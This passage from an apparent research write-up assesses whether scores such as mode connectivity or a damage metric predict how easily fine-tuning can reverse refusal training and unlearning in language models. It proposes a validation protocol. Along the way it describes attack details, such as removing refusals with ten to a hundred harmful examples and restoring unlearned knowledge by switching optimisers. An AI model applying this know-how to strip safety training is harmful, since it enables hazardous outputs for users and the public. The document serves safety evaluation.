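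Two other results count against mode connectivity as a predictor. Chen and colleagues measured the barrier between the original and unlearned models on TOFU and found none for 42 models trained with dense methods or pruned with FRP, although these models differed greatly in regain. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compared unlearning on a small part of the forget set with unlearning on all of it. The resulting models looked equally good by mode connectivity, but those unlearned on less data could be less robust to fine-tuning.

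### When to run the fine-tuning test instead

A developer with one finished model should usually test it directly by fine-tuning it. The test takes half an hour on one graphics card, which is a short time before a release, and a successful attack proves that the intervention is reversible, which no indirect score can do. Testing refusals takes especially little data, since ten to a hundred harmful examples can be enough to remove them, according to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026).

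An indirect score makes more sense early on, when there are many candidates. Attacking 200 versions of a 1B model at 30 minutes each takes 100 hours. Scoring them all with FRAG takes about 83 minutes, and attacking only the best 20 takes another 10 hours. This is worthwhile if the score ranks the candidates even moderately well, because the attacks will reveal most of its mistakes.

Prompting takes even less compute. Sondej and colleagues put five examples of hazardous questions and answers in the prompt. A Llama model unlearned with NPO then answered 51.1% of new questions correctly, almost the same as the original model's 51.7%, while a RepSelect model answered 0.1%. A model that fails this test needs no further testing, but fine-tuning may still restore one that passes. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored collapsed models when such prompts could not.

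A single fine-tuning run can also make a model look more durable than it is. Chen and colleagues attacked an RMU model with different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. At the same learning rate, plain gradient descent restored nothing, Adafactor wrecked the model's general ability, and Adagrad raised extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.597. A trial should therefore cover several settings and include a model known to be fragile. If the attack can't restore that model's lost capability, it is too weak to show that another model is durable.

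### A fair validation

To test whether damage or another predictor works as an early warning, researchers would need to publish the score and its threshold before running any attacks. They would then apply both to all four kinds of intervention: refusal training, RLHF, circuit breakers and unlearning. They should test several methods of each kind, at several strengths.

The comparison should use models with equal suppression, meaning the same attack success rate for refusals or the same remaining accuracy for unlearned knowledge. Otherwise a score could predict well just by detecting which interventions suppressed more. The comparison should also exclude collapsed models, using a rule set in advance that covers over-refusal as well as lost ability. Without that rule, RepBend would count as a durable success.

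The study should include controls that nobody would release, such as random noise and an untouched model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, shows why. When it used probes to look for remaining knowledge, a model that had never unlearned anything scored 0.993 for forgetting, slightly better than the 0.984 of a model that had never seen the material. A score that fails such a check can't be a valid measure.

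The attacks should fine-tune on harmless, related and harmful data at several learning rates, because a finding can hold in one set-up but not another. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removing two directions from the fine-tuning update restored refusals in four models, but on Llama-3.1-8B the method worked less well after ordinary changes to the training and failed against an attacker who anticipated it. Tests of unlearning should also run the same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the forget set, as *Open-MMUnlearning* does, to separate recovery from new learning.

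The damage score should be judged by its performance on held-out methods. Holding out individual runs is not enough, because runs of the same method resemble each other. Researchers should report what share of reversible interventions the score missed and what share of unflagged interventions were reversible, alongside the base rate of reversibility and the results of a short trial fine-tuning.

It would take a lot of data to show that the absence of a damage warning reliably means safety training is hard to undo. Even if no unflagged intervention proved reversible, researchers would need to test at least 29 independent ones to say with 95% confidence that the true rate of reversibility among them was below 10%. A first study could more realistically test whether a damage score ranks new methods better than initial refusal strength or remaining knowledge does. If it did, developers should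 try to optimise against the score, and researchers should repeat the attacks on the resulting models.
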